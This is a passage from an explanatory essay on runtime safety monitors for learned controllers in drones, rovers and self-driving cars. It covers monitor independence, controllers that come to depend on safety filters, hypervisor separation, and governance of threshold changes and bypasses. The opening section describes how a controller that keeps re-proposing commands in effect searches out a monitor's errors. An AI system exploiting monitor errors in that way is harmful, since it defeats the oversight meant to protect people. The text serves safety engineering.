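Wan and colleagues also show how a controller can defeat a monitor unintentionally. Many learned planners propose another command when the monitor rejects the first, and with enough tries this is in effect a search for the monitor's mistakes. Suppose all the proposals are unsafe, and the monitor has a 5 percent chance of wrongly accepting each one. If its errors are independent, it will accept at least one of ten proposals 40 percent of the time, and at least one of 50 proposals 92 percent of the time.

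The remedy is to have the monitor compute a set of acceptable commands, with engineers limiting the chance that the set contains any unsafe command. The guarantee then holds whichever command the controller picks. It doesn't hold if the monitor relaxes its check when the controller reports high confidence, since a faulty controller can report high confidence every time. These results are purely theoretical and assume engineers already have a verified backup and a correct way to determine which commands are safe in each state.

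### Can the monitor stay simpler than the controller?

Sha's sorting example worked because the list contained everything needed to check it. In traffic, much of the difficulty is detecting what is on the road and predicting what it will do, and a monitor needs some of this information too. Bansal and colleagues say that nobody had built a backup that could do everything a self-driving car must do without essentially duplicating its driving software. They therefore protect against one type of fault at a time and require the backup only to reach a safe state.

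This keeps the monitor simple but makes it stop too often. Lane detection made the stops less frequent, and predicting pedestrians' movements might reduce them further, but each addition makes the monitor more complicated and more likely to share the controller's mistakes. For a car in mixed traffic, a monitor probably can't be simple, independent and unobtrusive at once. Engineers can still give a simple monitor the final say over a narrow danger, such as driving into a stationary object, but its proof doesn't justify trusting it with the rest of driving.

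### Controllers that come to depend on the monitor

A monitor can become less independent as the controller adapts to it. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 controllers, some with monitors and some without, to balance a simulated pendulum or dock a simulated spacecraft. They then tested each controller with and without a monitor running.

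In these experiments, controllers sometimes came to depend on the monitor. In one set of two-dimensional docking tests, controllers trained with a monitor succeeded 92 percent of the time with it and 34 percent without it. Penalising them for triggering the monitor narrowed the gap to 73 and 46 percent. With the same type of monitor and training method, the pendulum controllers succeeded every time, with or without the monitor. Whether a controller became dependent was partly due to chance, since results varied between training runs that differed only in their random starting values.

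Later work shows that a controller can perform its task without the monitor and still depend on it for safety. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained controllers to fly a simulated drone around a figure of eight. Some controllers trained with a safety filter and received a penalty proportional to the square of the filter's correction. The table gives the controllers' average scores out of 250.

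| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202 | 202 |

With the stronger penalties, removing the filter barely changed the average score. But without it, every group of controllers broke the safety limits, though those with stronger penalties did so less. The task encouraged these violations because the path extended slightly beyond the permitted area, so a drone that followed it perfectly would break a limit. A team looking only at the scores could easily conclude that the filter was no longer necessary.

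The rewards used in training also affect how heavily a controller relies on its monitor. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, trained controllers to choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. The controllers gained points for waiting longer, which saves communication, and lost 100 points for each override. In tests on a simulated drone, one controller learned to wait 94 percent of the maximum time without triggering the monitor. But when the researchers increased the reward for waiting, some controllers waited too long and the monitor had to intervene repeatedly.

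Researchers now often accept the dependence between controller and filter and keep the filter in place. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes controllers that learn to "cooperate with the filter" and calls it critical to use the same filter in training and operation. Theorems like that of Oh and colleagues assume a perfect filter. *FAITH* (2026) contains a similar result but acknowledges that a learned filter only approximates a perfect one, so the result does not guarantee how the finished controller will behave.

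If a controller has trained behind a monitor, engineers may not be able to replace the monitor without retraining the controller. They also can't assume that the controller still issues dangerous commands as rarely as it did before, so they need to keep measuring how often it does, including the commands the monitor blocks.

### Drivers who use added safety to go faster

People adapt to protection too. Suppose new brakes increase a car's deceleration from 6 to 8 metres per second squared. A driver who used to travel at 20 metres per second can now travel at 23 and still stop in the same 33 metres. If the driver speeds up to 23, the better brakes save time instead of preventing crashes, and any crash in which the driver fails to brake involves a third more energy.

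In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had offset the benefit of new car-safety rules by driving more dangerously, so the rules had not reduced road deaths overall. Later research mostly points to a smaller effect that varies with the type of protection. Assum and colleagues (1999) found that Norwegian drivers went faster and concentrated less after a road got lighting. Sagberg and colleagues (1997) observed taxis in Oslo and found that those with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle in front more closely. But Cohen and Einav (2003) found that greater use of seat belts in the United States reduced deaths, with no significant sign that it made people drive more dangerously.

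One explanation is that drivers adapt to changes they notice while driving. Lighting changes the view of the road, while a seat belt does little until there is a crash. If this is right, learned controllers should adapt more than people do, because training repeatedly exposes them to the monitor's effects and rewards them for any time they save. But developers can penalise a learned controller for every override, which is much harder to do with a driver.

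Protection can still help when drivers adapt to it. Automatic emergency braking roughly halved rear-end crashes, and that figure already includes any change in how people drove.

### Sharing a chip

The safest way to separate a monitor from a learned controller is to run them on different computers, but this adds size, weight and power consumption. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* describes separating them on a single chip with a hypervisor, a small program that divides one computer into several virtual ones. The learned controller runs on one virtual computer. Another runs the monitor and the backup controller, and only that one can send commands to the motors. A crash or an intruder on the learned controller's side should therefore not affect the monitor.

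The researchers first tested the design on a pendulum balanced upright on a rotating arm. The monitor combined the pendulum's angles and speeds into one number, which was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup was certain to recover. It switched to the backup at 1 and returned control to the learned controller at 0.1. When someone pushed the pendulum too hard for the learned controller to keep it balanced, the backup recovered it.

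The monitor also switched to the backup if the learned controller was late. Commands were due every 4 milliseconds, and the slowest of 10,000 took 3.98, which leaves almost no margin. To save time, the researchers had the monitor check only the current state instead of predicting the next one. They acknowledge that guaranteeing stability requires the prediction, but say that omitting it never caused a problem in their experiments.

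The second test used a wheeled rover in a corridor. Its monitor lowered the speed limit as the rover approached a wall or obstacle and stopped the rover if it got too close. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor ordered a stop within a tenth of a second. They also simulated an attack by doubling the neural network's speed commands. The monitor reduced the speed near the walls, and the rover finished the course without an emergency stop.

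This shows that the monitor can handle bad commands, but nobody tried to break through the hypervisor, so its ability to keep out an attacker is untested. Three of the researchers hold shares in the company that makes the hypervisor, so an independent test would be especially useful.

The two sides still run on one chip, so a failure of the chip or its power supply would stop the monitor and the backup along with the learned controller. Engineers can guard against this with brakes that engage when the signal stops, if stopping is safe. The rover's learned controller and monitor also got their distances from the same laser scanner. The researchers assumed that the scanner worked and recommend adding a separate check for sensor faults.

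The rover also shows how quickly a monitor can become complicated. The pendulum's monitor and backup needed one of the chip's four main processor cores and a small operating system. The rover's needed two cores, a version of Linux, and a large robotics software package that sometimes behaved unexpectedly. Engineers have to verify or trust every piece of software on the monitor's side.

### Who sets the threshold and who can approve a bypass

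Technical separation helps little if one manager can both weaken the controller's safeguards and switch off the monitor. In Tempe, the same company had delayed emergency braking in its own software and disabled Volvo's. An organisation can make both the controller and the monitor fail, just as a broken shared sensor can, and a beta factor for sensors doesn't include that risk.

Even brief bypasses can let through more dangerous commands than the monitor's own errors do. Suppose a monitor misses one dangerous command in 100,000, but operators bypass it for one hour in 1,000, or about nine hours a year. If dangerous commands are equally likely at any time, about a hundred times as many will get through during the bypasses as during the rest of the year.

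The British express train that crashed at Southall in 1997 had a system that sounded a warning as the train approached a caution or stop signal and braked the train if the driver did not respond. Staff had switched the system off because of a fault but kept the train in passenger service. A more advanced protection system on board was not in use either. The driver missed two caution signals and braked too late for the red one, and the train hit a freight train, killing seven people. Both systems were separate from the driver, but the railway's rules and practices allowed the train to run at full speed without either.

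Industries with more experience of safety monitors take some decisions about them away from people under pressure to keep the machine running. In the United States, limits on a nuclear reactor's automatic shutdown settings are part of its operating licence, so the owner needs the regulator's approval to change them. In an emergency, staff may depart from the licence to protect the public, but they need approval from a licensed senior operator at minimum. That operator works for the plant but holds a personal licence that the regulator can revoke.

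IEC 61511 requires process plants to control bypasses of safety functions and have other protection in place while a function is out of service. The team that assesses the safety system must also include at least one senior person from outside the project's design team. An outsider is most useful if they can question the requirements as well as the design, because a separate team that works from the same list of hazards will miss any that the list leaves out.

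American self-driving car companies generally set their own monitors' thresholds and can change them with a software update. They know their vehicles best, and requiring outside approval for every change could delay safety improvements. A reasonable compromise is to let a company tighten a threshold by itself but require approval from someone outside the product team to loosen or bypass it. But a single change can reduce one risk and increase another. Lowering the braking threshold, for example, prevents more collisions with whatever is ahead but causes more false braking, so the approver needs figures for both before deciding whether the change makes the car safer.
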